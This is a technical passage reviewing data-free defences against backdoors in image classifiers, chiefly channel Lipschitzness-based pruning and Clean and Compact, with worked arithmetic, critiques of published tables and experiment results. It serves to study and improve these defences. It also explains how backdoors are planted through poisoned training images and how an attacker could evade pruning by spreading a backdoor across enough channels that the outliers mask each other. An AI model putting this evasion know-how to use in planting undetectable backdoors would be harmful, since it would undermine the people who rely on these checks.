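Channel B is the outlier, so CLP removes it. Channel A reacts to the trigger 3.6 times as strongly as B, but its norm is ordinary, so CLP keeps it.

Suppose the layer has two inputs and the trigger changes only the first, by 4. If channel A has weights (0.9, 0.44), its norm is about 1 and its output changes by 3.6. If channel B has weights (0.25, 2.49), its norm is about 2.5, but its output changes by only 1 because its large weight is on the input that the trigger doesn't change. B may respond to something useful, such as the edge of a wing, in which case pruning it would lower accuracy and leave the backdoor in place.

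Alignment can differ between channels by much more than it does here. For a row of 512 weights and a change in a random direction, the typical alignment is about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.044$. If training turns one row so that its alignment with the trigger's change is 0.5, that channel's TAC is about 11 times that of a typical channel with the same norm. A backdoor can therefore produce TAC outliers without raising any norm.

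Because $\Delta$ depends on the trigger, a defender cannot compute the alignment from the weights alone. Replacing CLP's reshaped-kernel score with the exact norm would still give the defender only one of the decomposition's two factors.

The premise that ordinary channels have low constants may also fail, because a channel could have a large norm if the ordinary task rewards sensitivity to a rare or faint feature. Clean networks are sensitive to small changes too. Zheng and colleagues mention adversarial attacks, in which an imperceptible perturbation makes a network misclassify an image, and those attacks need no backdoor. Some of the backdoor attacks that survive pruning also use imperceptible triggers.

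### Why training might raise the norm

For CLP to work, learning a backdoor has to raise the norms of the trigger channels as well as align them with the trigger. Xu and Koffas say that trigger channels usually produce higher activations when the trigger is present, and that backdoor training has to increase the size of these channels' weights substantially to achieve this. For this, they cite the papers that introduced the pruning defences adversarial neuron pruning, reconstructive neuron pruning and CLP itself. So the claim is partly an inference from the success of the methods it is meant to explain.

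Batch normalisation gives a reason to expect a high score, at least in an idealised case, because it divides a channel's output by its standard deviation over the training data. Suppose that, before normalisation, a channel outputs 0 on clean images and $h$ on triggered ones, and that a share $p$ of the training images carry the trigger. The standard deviation is then $h\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $0.3h$ at $p=10\%$ and about $0.1h$ at $p=1\%$. A channel that responds just as strongly to a feature found in half of all images has a standard deviation of $0.5h$, so normalisation divides its output by a larger number.

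When the trigger channel and the ordinary channel have the same filter norm and learned scale, the trigger channel's combined norm is 1.7 times the ordinary channel's at 10% poisoning and about 5 times at 1%. Batch normalisation also pools its statistics over all positions in the map, so a patch that affects only one corner accounts for an even smaller share of the pooled values.

A channel that responds to only a few images gets a large multiplier. But real trigger channels also respond to ordinary images, which raises their standard deviation and lowers the multiplier, and training can lower it further by shrinking the learned scale $\gamma$. The calculation also isn't specific to backdoors, since a channel that detects a rare but legitimate feature would get the same large multiplier.

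### The scatter plot

The direct evidence that the score tracks TAC comes from one network, a ResNet-18 that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, using a 3×3 patch and a single target class. They plotted the channels' TAC and UCLC against each other, layer by layer. In some layers a few channels had extremely high TAC, and most of these also had abnormally high UCLC.

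Zheng and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but they don't give a correlation coefficient or say how many high-TAC channels were exceptions. The plot covers only one attack. Pruning by score often removes the backdoor for other attacks too, but that is indirect evidence of the correlation.

Some correlation would appear in any network, because the norm is one of the factors of TAC. If every channel in a layer had an alignment of 0.1, TAC would be $0.1D$ times the norm, and the points would lie on a straight line even though no channel specialises in the trigger. Random noise or a slight brightening of the image could produce an upward slope in the same way. Making the same plot for a clean network, or for a harmless change of the same size, would help to test whether the backdoor is responsible. If the group of channels with both high TAC and high UCLC disappeared, the backdoor would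 be much more likely to have created it. Zheng and colleagues report neither comparison. Xu and Koffas make the comparison with clean networks for TAC but not for the scores.

The plot also doesn't show how many harmless channels CLP would prune. If most channels with high TAC have high UCLC, CLP will catch most of the trigger channels, but it will also prune any channels with high UCLC and low TAC. Suppose a layer has 5 trigger channels and CLP prunes 20 channels, including 4 of the 5. It has caught 80% of the trigger channels, but 16 of the 20 channels it removed were harmless.

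### Channel constants and the network's constant

In an appendix to *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues accept that a small trigger that changes the network's answer can be related to a high Lipschitz constant. But they object that this theory concerns the constant of the whole network, while Zheng and colleagues evaluate an upper bound on the constant of each channel without thoroughly discussing how the two constants are related.

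I think this objection is right, because the score doesn't include any of the weights applied after a channel. A channel's constant describes only the path from the input image to that channel. For the backdoor to work, the change caused by the trigger must also get from the channel to the target class's output. A channel can have an enormous constant and no influence on the output if every later weight applied to it is zero, while one with a moderate constant can matter a great deal if later layers amplify it.

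Zheng and colleagues explain their focus on channels by suggesting that controlling the Lipschitz constant of the whole network may be too strict a condition for removing a backdoor. A defender also couldn't use a single number for the network to choose which channels to prune. They contrast CLP with adversarial neuron pruning, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to changes in a channel, and argue that a channel's sensitivity to the input is closer to the essence of a backdoor attack. But both sensitivities matter, and each method measures only one of them.

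In the second part of the objection, Xu and colleagues cite research which found that estimating a Lipschitz constant from observed data is hard and usually gives a value that is too high. This applies to CLP only loosely, because CLP doesn't estimate anything from data, and the overestimate in the product over earlier layers cancels when channels in the same layer are compared.

The CLP paper also discusses the local Lipschitz constant, which bounds the slope only near a particular input. It suits the problem better because a trigger acts on real images. But computing it requires some images, and CLP assumes the defender has none.

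Xu and Koffas both worked on *BAN*, which raised the objection, yet they later used UCLC to pick out suspicious channels in their own experiments because it is quick and needs no data. This suggests that they find it useful, but the theoretical gap remains.

### Estimating TAC from clean images

A more recent method, from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025), tries to recover TAC itself without the trigger. It uses only the last hidden layer, where the effects of all earlier layers accumulate. Its version of TAC is signed, the average of the triggered output minus the clean output, so increases and decreases can cancel.

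For each class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that pushes every clean image in the defender's set into that class. If $h_i$ is the last hidden layer's output for image $i$, they minimise $\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2$ subject to

$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot(s_k+h_i)\ge 0\quad\text{for every image } i \text{ and every other class } j.$$

Each rival class needs only one condition, set by the image that is hardest to move. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine. A standard solver then finds the vector.

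The method picks the class with an unusually short vector as the target. Iwahana and colleagues subtract the mean length over all classes from each vector's length, divide by the standard deviation, and flag a class on CIFAR-10 if the result is below −2. For six attacks, the true target scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other class scored below −0.55. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. They then use the target's vector to estimate TAC, plot the estimate against the real values, and describe the two as strongly similar.

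They look for a short vector because triggers are small, which they take to mean that the change in the last hidden layer must be small too. This doesn't follow, and it fits poorly with CLP's argument, which depends on the network amplifying a small change into a large one. The calculation gives the smallest change that would be enough, and a real trigger may cause a much larger one. The close match with measured TAC is therefore an experimental result, and the argument doesn't guarantee it for new attacks.

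The short vectors are also relevant to CLP's premise that the trigger causes a large change. Iwahana and colleagues attribute them to backdoor training pulling the target class's decision boundary closer to the clean images. If so, the trigger doesn't have to move an image as far to cross the boundary, and its channels need less amplification.

Iwahana and colleagues report that the channels selected by earlier methods, including CLP, often overlap poorly with the ones that have high TAC. They describe CLP as treating channels with large weights as if they had large TAC. In the last hidden layer, they found reconstructive neuron pruning the most consistent of the existing methods, with good overlap on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

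Finding the right channels may not be enough to remove a backdoor, either. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned the fifth of channels selected by their own estimate, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.71% to 46.02%, and accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.69%. Xu and Koffas did much better with the true TAC, though they could adjust the threshold for each attack. Iwahana and colleagues got the ASR down to 2.43% by keeping the channels and fine-tuning the network to classify images correctly even with the vector added.

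Both the estimate and the fine-tuning need clean images from the same distribution as the training data. In the main experiments, the defender had 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10).

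## The pruning rule, its threshold and its first results

A defender without images can't measure the trigger-activated change, so CLP relies on the channel scores alone. It removes a channel when its score is far above the layer's average, with the threshold $u$, set by the defender, determining how far. Much of what CLP can and can't do follows from simple arithmetic on $u$ and the number of channels in a layer.

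### The algorithm

Zheng and colleagues go through the convolutional layers one at a time. For a layer with $K$ channels, the steps are:

1. Multiply each filter by $|a_k|$, the fixed gain of the batch normalisation that follows it.
2. Reshape each filter into a matrix and take its spectral norm. This is the channel score, $\sigma_k$.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the layer:

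$$m=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k,\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\sigma_k-m)^2}.$$

4. Mark every channel with $\sigma_k>m+u\,d$.
5. After the last layer, set the marked channels to zero.

If the scores in a layer have mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.3, the limit at $u=3$ is 2.1. In another layer with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the limit is 3.5. CLP would remove a channel with a score of 3 from the first layer but keep one with the same score in the second.

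The printed pseudocode leaves out the first step, which is to combine the convolution with its batch normalisation. That step is described only in the text. The pseudocode instead reshapes the raw filters and takes their norms, so a programmer who followed it literally would rank the channels by different numbers.

The algorithm works only on convolution weights, so it never changes the final classifier layer. In ResNet-18, three of the shortcuts contain a convolution, and Zheng and colleagues plot the scores for each as a separate layer. Counting these, the network has 20 layers to score, five each with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, for a total of 4,800 channels.

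CLP prunes the network in one pass and doesn't recompute the scores afterward. It doesn't check whether the network contains a backdoor, so if a clean network has a few channels with unusually high scores, CLP removes those too.

### What the zeroed channel still outputs

Zheng and colleagues prune by multiplying a layer's filters by a mask of ones and zeros. They don't mention the channel's batch normalisation parameters.

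If a program leaves those parameters in place, the pruned channel still outputs the constant

$$\beta_k-a_k\mu_k.$$

Suppose a channel has $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$, a stored mean of −2 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, so its gain is 2. On the training images, its normalised output averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After pruning, its output is 4 at every position of every image, which is four standard deviations above its training average. If the trigger works by pushing this channel up, the pruned channel behaves a little as if the trigger were always present. If the stored mean were +2, the output would be −4, which a ReLU would set to zero.

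The leftover constant grows with the gain, and CLP tends to select channels with a large gain, so the problem may be worse for the pruned channels than for others. Setting $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ to zero as well fixes this, because the channel's output is then exactly zero, whatever its filter contains. Two implementations of CLP that mark the same channels could return networks that behave differently if only one of them does this. Anyone who reports results for CLP should state which parameters the program sets to zero.

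In a ResNet, a feature map may still be nonzero even when the pruned channel outputs exactly zero, because each block adds its shortcut to the output of its second convolution before the ReLU. If the trigger adds 5 to a channel through the convolution and 3 through the shortcut, pruning the convolution's channel removes only the 5. To remove the 3, CLP has to find the channel that produced it in an earlier layer or in the shortcut's own convolution.

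### The most channels that CLP can remove

The threshold puts a ceiling on how much of a layer CLP can prune, whatever the scores are. Let $p$ be the share of channels above the limit, and let $e$ be their average distance above the layer's mean. By definition of the limit, $e>u\,d$. The other channels have to balance them, so on average they lie $pe/(1-p)$ below the mean. The variance of the scores is at least the variance we would get by moving every channel to its group's average:

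$$d^2\;\ge\;p\,e^2+(1-p)\left(\frac{pe}{1-p}\right)^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^2\;>\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,u^2d^2.$$

Dividing by $d^2$ and rearranging gives

$$p<\frac{1}{1+u^2}.$$

This is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. Because a layer can only lose whole channels, the ceilings for ResNet-18 are:

| Threshold $u$ | Ceiling | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels | Whole network (4,800) |
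|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6 | 12 | 25 | 51 | 470 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 170 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 50 |

Zheng and colleagues justify the rule differently, as the common dividing line for outliers in a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If the scores followed that distribution, only 0.135% of them, or about six or seven of the 4,800 channels, would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and at $u=5$ CLP would almost never remove anything. But the scores need not be Gaussian. They can't be negative, and a few channels with large gains can stretch the upper end of the distribution. CLP could remove anywhere from zero to 470 channels at $u=3$, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many it removed in their experiments.

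The ceiling is useful to a defender who can't check accuracy, because at $u=3$ CLP always prunes less than a tenth of each layer's channels, and several other pruning defences do serious damage once they prune that much. But the ceiling also means that CLP fails if the attacker spreads the backdoor across too many channels.

### How outliers hide each other

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 58 ordinary channels score 1 and six trigger channels score 3. The mean is 1.19 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the limit at $u=3$ is 2.94, and CLP removes all six trigger channels.

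If there are seven trigger channels, the mean rises to 1.22 and the standard deviation to 0.62. This puts the limit at 3.09, so CLP removes none of them.

| Trigger channels, each scoring 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit at $u=3$ | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 64 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 2.94 | 6 |
| 7 of 64 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 3.09 | 0 |

A higher score wouldn't expose the seven channels. If each of them scored 300, the mean would be about 34, the standard deviation about 93 and the limit about 314. Outliers raise the same mean and standard deviation that CLP uses to judge them. When $r$ channels share one high score and the rest share a low one, each outlier is exactly

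$$\sqrt{\frac{K-r}{r}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however high its score. For six of 64 channels this is 3.11, and for seven it is 2.85.

Statisticians call this masking. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) gives a closed formula for the most standard deviations an outlier can lie from the mean, given the sample size and number of outliers. It also shows that masking gets worse as the number of outliers grows in a sample of fixed size. In its practical example, an administrator who uses this kind of rule on a group of hard disks can overlook several slow disks because they mask one another.

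With a single outlier the formula gives $\sqrt{K-1}$, the largest value possible in a layer of $K$ channels. For 64 channels this is $\sqrt{63}\approx7.94$, so at $u=9$ CLP can never remove a channel from such a layer, even if one channel scores a million and the others score 1. At this threshold a layer needs at least 83 channels before CLP can remove one. In narrow networks the limit also matters at lower thresholds. Some small ResNets for CIFAR-10 start with layers of 16 channels, where the largest possible value is 3.87, so CLP could remove at most one channel at $u=3$ and none at $u=5$.

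Zheng and colleagues divide by $K$ to compute the standard deviation, as in the formula above. Some standard software divides by $K-1$ by default, which makes the limit slightly higher. With 64 channels the difference is under 1%, and CLP would still remove a group of six outliers but miss a group of seven.

One channel with a very high score can raise the limit enough that CLP misses a trigger channel. Suppose 62 channels score 1, a harmless channel scores 11 and a trigger channel scores 3. The limit is 4.97, so CLP removes the harmless channel and keeps the trigger channel. A second pass over the remaining 63 channels would lower the limit to 1.78 and remove the trigger channel. But repeated passes also remove the ceiling on total pruning, because each pass can prune up to a tenth of the remaining channels, and a defender without images cannot tell when to stop.

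A more direct remedy is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't change much. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) recommends replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. A single extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but the median still works when almost 50% of the values are outliers. In the example with seven trigger channels, suppose the ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2. The robust limit at $u=3$ is then about 1.5, and the defender finds all seven.

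But the robust rule has no 10% ceiling. If 20 of the 64 channels had high scores because they detect useful features, it would remove all 20, and the defender wouldn't see the damage. When many channels stand out, CLP's rule tends to leave the network unchanged, so the backdoor may survive but the classifier still works. Zheng and colleagues don't compare the two rules, so we don't know which works better on real networks.

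### Choosing $u$ without images

Zheng and colleagues show that $u$ has a wide safe range by lowering it from 10 to 0 and measuring ACC and ASR. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five attacks: BadNets with one target class, BadNets with all-to-all targets, Blended, Trojan and the label-consistent attack. As $u$ fell, ASR dropped quickly to near zero, while ACC began to fall only later. They use the interval between these two drops to measure how much freedom the defender has in choosing $u$.

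This is better evidence for CLP than the scatter plot because it tests the effect of removing high-scoring channels. CLP prunes the highest-scoring channels first, and the backdoor fails before ordinary classification does. The channels that the backdoor needs tend to have some of the highest scores in their layers, at least for these five attacks.

The interval varies by attack. For Blended, any $u$ from 3 to 5 gives similar results. The label-consistent attack has the narrowest interval, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that its trigger channels have lower scores than those of other attacks. They don't show the same curves for WaNet or the input-aware attack, whose triggers vary from image to image. CLP reduced the input-aware attack least at the default setting, so its curve would have been the most informative.

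For some attacks, the ASR rises back to 100% as $u$ approaches zero. Zheng and colleagues explain that CLP has then pruned nearly all the channels and the predictions no longer make sense. This overstates the pruning, since at $u=0$ CLP removes the channels that score above their layer's mean, which is about half of them if the scores are symmetric. But losing half of every layer is enough to ruin a network. If the ruined network happens to assign every image to the target class, the ASR is 100% and the ACC is 10%, although the backdoor may be gone.

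The best threshold also depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in two sizes each of ResNet, VGG (an older design with no shortcuts) and SENet (a ResNet that also reweights its channels). The best $u$ for VGG-16 was about 9, which wouldn't work for the other architectures. They recommend a $u$ between 3 and 4 for networks in general, and found VGG and SENet less sensitive to the choice than ResNet.

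The standard VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with 4,224 channels in total. Because of the ceiling, CLP at $u=9$ can't prune the first two layers, which have 64 channels each, and can remove at most 47 channels from the rest. Removing at most about 1% of the channels, all with extreme scores, was therefore enough to make the backdoor fail. This is strong evidence that trigger channels stand out, but it comes from the simplest attack.

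The defaults are $u=3$ for CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ for Tiny ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose 5, which is outside the range of 3 to 4 they recommend. They used the same architecture for both datasets, so the difference must come from the data or the training. A defender whose model was trained on other data has no rule for predicting the right value.

Researchers can avoid the problem by trying many values of $u$. BackdoorBench, a shared library for testing backdoor defences, includes a version of CLP called *defense.clp* that accepts a minimum and maximum for $u$ and the number of values to try between them. It loads the backdoored model and triggered test images, then reports ACC and ASR after pruning. This is a sensible way to study CLP, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose $u$ this way. Results for the best $u$ from such a search therefore overstate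 what CLP achieves in its intended setting.

### The 2022 experiments

In the main experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on about 95% of the training data and poisoned 10% of the images. The all-to-one attacks targeted class 0. The trigger patch was 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5×5 on Tiny ImageNet. They ran seven attacks on each dataset, but used the sample-specific attack only on Tiny ImageNet because it needs larger images.

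| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR before → after (%) | CIFAR-10: ACC lost (points) | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before → after (%) | Tiny ImageNet: ACC lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100.00 → 1.38 | 0.40 | 99.89 → 0.61 | 0.05 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 → 1.06 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Trojan | 100.00 → 2.06 | 0.52 | 99.99 → 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Label-consistent | 100.00 → 2.84 | 1.25 | 84.74 → 0.41 | 0.23 |
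| Blended | 99.62 → 1.90 | 0.10 | 99.70 → 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 → 9.88 | 1.09 | 98.28 → 8.70 | 2.31 |
| WaNet | 99.67 → 0.56 | 0.44 | 99.92 → 1.57 | 1.24 |
| Sample-specific | – | – | 99.78 → 0.42 | 3.02 |
| **Mean** | 98.72 → 2.81 | 0.67 | 97.47 → 1.89 | 1.04 |

An ASR of 1% or 2% is close to what a clean network would give. If a ten-class classifier is wrong on 7% of images and its errors are spread evenly, it puts an image into any particular wrong class about 0.8% of the time. By that standard, CLP removed most of these backdoors almost completely.

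The input-aware attack is the exception on both datasets. Without it, the mean ASR on CIFAR-10 would be 1.63%. On Tiny ImageNet, most of the accuracy loss comes from the three attacks whose triggers differ between images. Accuracy falls by an average of 2.19 points for these attacks, against 0.17 for the four with a fixed trigger. This may be because a detector for many different triggers shares more of its channels with ordinary features, but Zheng and colleagues don't test this.

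They compared CLP with four defences that had access to clean images, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The defences were plain fine-tuning, neural attention distillation (NAD), and the two usual baselines, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the backdoored network to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in the image its layers respond most.

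| Defence | CIFAR-10: mean ASR (worst attack) | CIFAR-10: mean ACC | Tiny ImageNet: mean ASR (worst attack) | Tiny ImageNet: mean ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.07 (99.99) | 92.47 | 55.93 (99.26) | 58.91 |
| Fine-pruning | 39.29 (93.21) | 90.82 | 47.21 (99.59) | 58.95 |
| NAD | 3.67 (10.61) | 92.78 | 45.57 (95.05) | 59.88 |
| ANP | 18.23 (86.22) | 92.54 | 17.62 (86.98) | 60.91 |
| CLP | 2.81 (9.88) | 93.36 | 1.89 (8.70) | 62.39 |

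The two mean ASRs for NAD are recalculated from its results for the individual attacks, because the printed means are wrong.

CLP never left an attack with an ASR above 10%, while each of the other four defences left at least one attack above 85% on at least one dataset. Some of them did beat CLP on individual attacks. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.39%, compared with 2.84% for CLP, and fine-pruning reduced that of the input-aware attack on Tiny ImageNet to 0.21%, compared with 8.70% for CLP.

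The people who designed the method produced these results, and they report one figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs. The rival defences also had few images to work with. ANP's poor mean on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from a single failure, on the all-to-all attack, and without that attack the mean would be 6.90%. Other researchers later tested CLP against newer attacks and got much more mixed results.

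CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary desktop CPU, while the other defences took between 12.35 and 25.68 seconds on a graphics card. Zheng and colleagues call this "almost five times faster" than the quickest rival, though the ratio is 4.3. CLP needs only one small spectral norm per channel, so anyone who can download a model can run it without a graphics card. This matters more than the speed, since 12 seconds is no obstacle either.

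### Errors in the published tables

The conference version and the preprint by Zheng and colleagues contain the same apparent errors, and some of them affect what we can conclude.

In the CIFAR-10 results, NAD and ANP have identical ACC and ASR for three of the seven attacks: 91.67% and 5.40% for BadNets with one target, 93.52% and 10.61% for the input-aware attack, and 94.12% and 0.51% for WaNet. Two different methods are unlikely to match to two decimal places on all six figures, so someone probably copied figures from one column to the other. The printed mean ASR for NAD is 4.30%, but its seven results average 3.67%. On Tiny ImageNet, NAD's printed mean ASR is 62.13%, but its results average 45.57%, which the next row lists as its average drop in ASR.

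These errors weaken the comparison with NAD and ANP on CIFAR-10. CLP's own means agree with its individual results on both datasets.

Zheng and colleagues also write that fine-pruning was the best defence against the label-consistent attack, but on CIFAR-10 they report an ASR of 93.21% for that combination, the worst of the five defences. Their description of the experiments credits the Blended attack to a paper about a different backdoor that uses reflections as triggers, while their results tables credit Chen and colleagues. This is most likely only a wrong citation.

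The most important error is in the experiment on poisoning rates, in which Zheng and colleagues repeated five attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned. The rows for 1% and 10% look reversed. Nearly all the figures in the row labelled 1% match the main experiment, which used 10%. The authors write that the label-consistent attack did best against CLP at 1%, with an ASR of about 10%, but the only such figure, 10.04%, is in the row labelled 10%. The results before pruning in that row also fit a low poisoning rate. Clean accuracy is higher, and Blended reached an ASR of only 83.63%, against 100% in the other two rows.

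With the labels swapped, the ASRs after pruning are as follows.

| Images poisoned | BadNets, one target | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Label-consistent | Blended | Mean ASR | Mean ACC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.76 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 10.04 | 0.83 | 3.54 | 1.17 |
| 5% | 6.42 | 0.76 | 5.56 | 5.96 | 2.34 | 4.21 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.38 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 2.84 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the poisoning rate makes little difference holds for the all-to-all attack, but for the label-consistent attack, the ASR after pruning rises steadily as the attacker poisons fewer images. On average, the 10% rate used in the main experiments was the easiest of the three, with the lowest remaining ASR and the smallest loss of accuracy.

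The idealised calculation for batch normalisation suggested instead that CLP would find a trigger channel more easily at 1% than at 10%. Results from five attacks on one architecture can't settle the question, but they give no sign that rarer triggers are easier to find.

Zheng and colleagues do not regard an ASR of about 10% as a considerable threat, but that depends on how often the attacker can try. If each triggered image has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits ten images has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

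## Singular values and weight norms as signals

CLP scores every channel and deletes those with unusually high scores. This fails if the backdoor is a pattern shared by many channels, none of which stands out alone. *Clean and Compact*, by Phan and colleagues, presents a method for defenders who have no images. It breaks a whole layer's weights into components that can each span many channels, and weakens the strongest ones. Simpler methods use only the size of a channel's weights, or only the final classifier layer, which CLP leaves unchanged.

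### Splitting a layer into components

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional tensor $W$, with $O$ output channels, $I$ input channels and $K\times K$ filter positions. CLP splits this tensor into one matrix per output channel. Phan and colleagues instead flatten the whole tensor into two matrices, one with a row per output channel and the other with a row per input channel.

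They then take the singular value decomposition of both matrices. Decomposing the matrix with output rows gives a set of output patterns. Each pattern is a list of $O$ numbers for how much each output channel takes part, and its singular value measures how strong the pattern is in the weights. The matrix with input rows gives input patterns in the same way. The Tucker-2 decomposition puts the pieces together:

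$$W=G\times_1U_1\times_2U_2.$$

The columns of $U_1$ are the output patterns and those of $U_2$ are the input patterns. The core $G$ is a kernel that connects each input pattern to each output pattern. The symbols $\times_1$ and $\times_2$ stand for multiplication along the output and input dimensions. The layer in effect mixes its inputs according to $U_2$, applies the filters in $G$, and mixes the results into output channels according to $U_1$. The network's function doesn't change as long as the defender keeps every pattern.

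Layers differ in the typical size of their weights, so Phan and colleagues normalise the singular values within each layer:

$$\sigma^{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sigma-m_\sigma}{s_\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the singular values from both matrices, and $m_\sigma$ and $s_\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. A component with a normalised value of 8 is eight standard deviations above its layer's average.

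They hypothesise that the components with the highest normalised values cause the difference between the network's activations on triggered and clean images. They tested this on a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor by weakening more and more of the top components. The last convolutional layer's response to triggered images shrank towards its response to clean images, which hardly changed. This shows that the top components matter for that backdoor, but not that they matter only for it. The method's accuracy losses suggest that some of them also help with ordinary classification.

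### Scaling instead of deleting

Phan and colleagues choose a threshold $\tau$ and shrink any component whose normalised singular value is above it. With $\tau=4$, the value they use in their experiments, a component with a value of 8 keeps half its strength. They scale the core along its output dimension and again along its input dimension, so an entry that belongs to a strong pattern in both shrinks twice.

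Because $\tau$ counts standard deviations above the mean, only a limited share of singular values can exceed the threshold, just as CLP can prune only a limited share of channels. Whatever the weights are, fewer than 1 in 17 of a layer's singular values can be more than four standard deviations above their mean. Outliers can also mask each other, as they do for CLP.

The formula that Phan and colleagues print doesn't match their description. It multiplies each slice of the core by

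$$\min\!\left(\frac{\tau\,s_\sigma}{\sigma^{\text{norm}}},\,1\right),$$

which has an extra factor $s_\sigma$. It also gives a negative multiplier for every component below the layer's average, since those have negative normalised values, although the text promises to leave such components alone. The formula would work with the raw singular value in the denominator. In a layer with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a singular value of 5 would then shrink to 2, while the rule in the text would shrink it to 2.5. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between these versions.

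Both versions use only the convolution's weights, without the gains from batch normalisation that CLP folds into its scores.

The method weakens the strongest components and also uses the same decomposition to compress the network. Phan and colleagues sort the raw singular values of all layers together, keep the largest until they reach a target size, and drop the rest.

### Repair with generated images

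Scaling lowers accuracy, so Phan and colleagues follow it with brief fine-tuning. This stage is data-free only in the sense that the defender generates the images.

To limit the backdoor's influence, they optimise 5,120 synthetic images on the purified network until it assigns each image to its intended class and the images produce means and standard deviations in each layer close to those stored by batch normalisation. These stored statistics summarise the original training data, including any poisoned images, and a network without batch normalisation wouldn't have them.

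During fine-tuning, the purified network copies the backdoored one's outputs on the synthetic images. So that it doesn't relearn the backdoor, Phan and colleagues add a term that rewards the two networks for disagreeing on images that might act like triggered ones. With $F_{\text{poi}}$ the backdoored network and $F$ the purified one, they minimise

$$\|F_{\text{poi}}(x)-F(x)\|_2^2-\gamma\,\|F_{\text{poi}}(x+\delta)-F(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

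Here $x$ is a synthetic image and $\delta$ is adversarial noise, a small change (at most 0.5 in the 2-norm) that raises the classification loss as much as possible. Phan and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that adversarial noise tends to exploit the backdoor in a poisoned network. They report that most of their noisy images were classified as the target class, which supports using them as stand-ins for triggered images. But in their algorithm the noise raises the loss of the purified network, where scaling has already weakened the backdoor, so it is less clear why the noise should resemble the trigger.

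The fine-tuning lasts five epochs and changes only the few parameters in the batch normalisation layers. These can raise or lower a channel's output but can't change its filter.

### Clean and Compact against CLP

Phan and colleagues tested six attacks: BadNets, Blended, input-aware, WaNet, Trojan and label-consistent. They poisoned 10% of the training images and also ran four of the attacks with all-to-all targets. For four of the all-to-one attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, they also report how the network behaves after scaling alone.

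| Attack | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | CLP: ACC / ASR (%) | Scaling only: ACC / ASR (%) | Scaling and repair: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.13 / 97.96 | 88.45 / 3.29 | 92.01 / 14.29 | 92.27 / 4.52 |
| Blended | 93.45 / 99.67 | 87.79 / 4.42 | 88.58 / 10.83 | 90.62 / 2.64 |
| Input-aware | 94.33 / 99.60 | 90.55 / 1.27 | 92.40 / 1.50 | 93.14 / 0.94 |
| WaNet | 93.71 / 99.32 | 89.68 / 1.64 | 88.14 / 3.04 | 91.51 / 1.79 |
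| **Mean** | 93.9 / 99.1 | 89.1 / 2.7 | 90.3 / 7.4 | 91.9 / 2.5 |

Scaling is the only part that needs nothing but the weights, and it left a higher ASR than CLP for all four attacks. The repair stage brings the mean ASR down to CLP's level and adds 1.6 points of accuracy. Repair isn't enough by itself, since fine-tuning without scaling left ASRs between 78.88% and 99.88%.

Over all six attacks, the full method averaged 91.82% accuracy and 2.18% ASR, against 89.33% and 2.35% for CLP. Phan and colleagues claim at least 2.5 points higher accuracy than CLP and a consistently lower ASR. But in their ten CIFAR-10 comparisons on ResNet-18, including the all-to-all attacks, the accuracy gain ranges from 1.05 to 5.83 points, and CLP has the lower ASR in five.

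The accuracy comparison also depends on how well Phan and colleagues ran CLP. In their experiments, CLP lowered accuracy by an average of 4.41 points across the six attacks, while the full version of Clean and Compact lowered it by 1.92. Zheng and colleagues used the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, and their CLP runs lost 0.63 points on the same six attacks. Phan and colleagues don't give the threshold $u$ they used for CLP, so a badly chosen threshold could explain much of their method's advantage.

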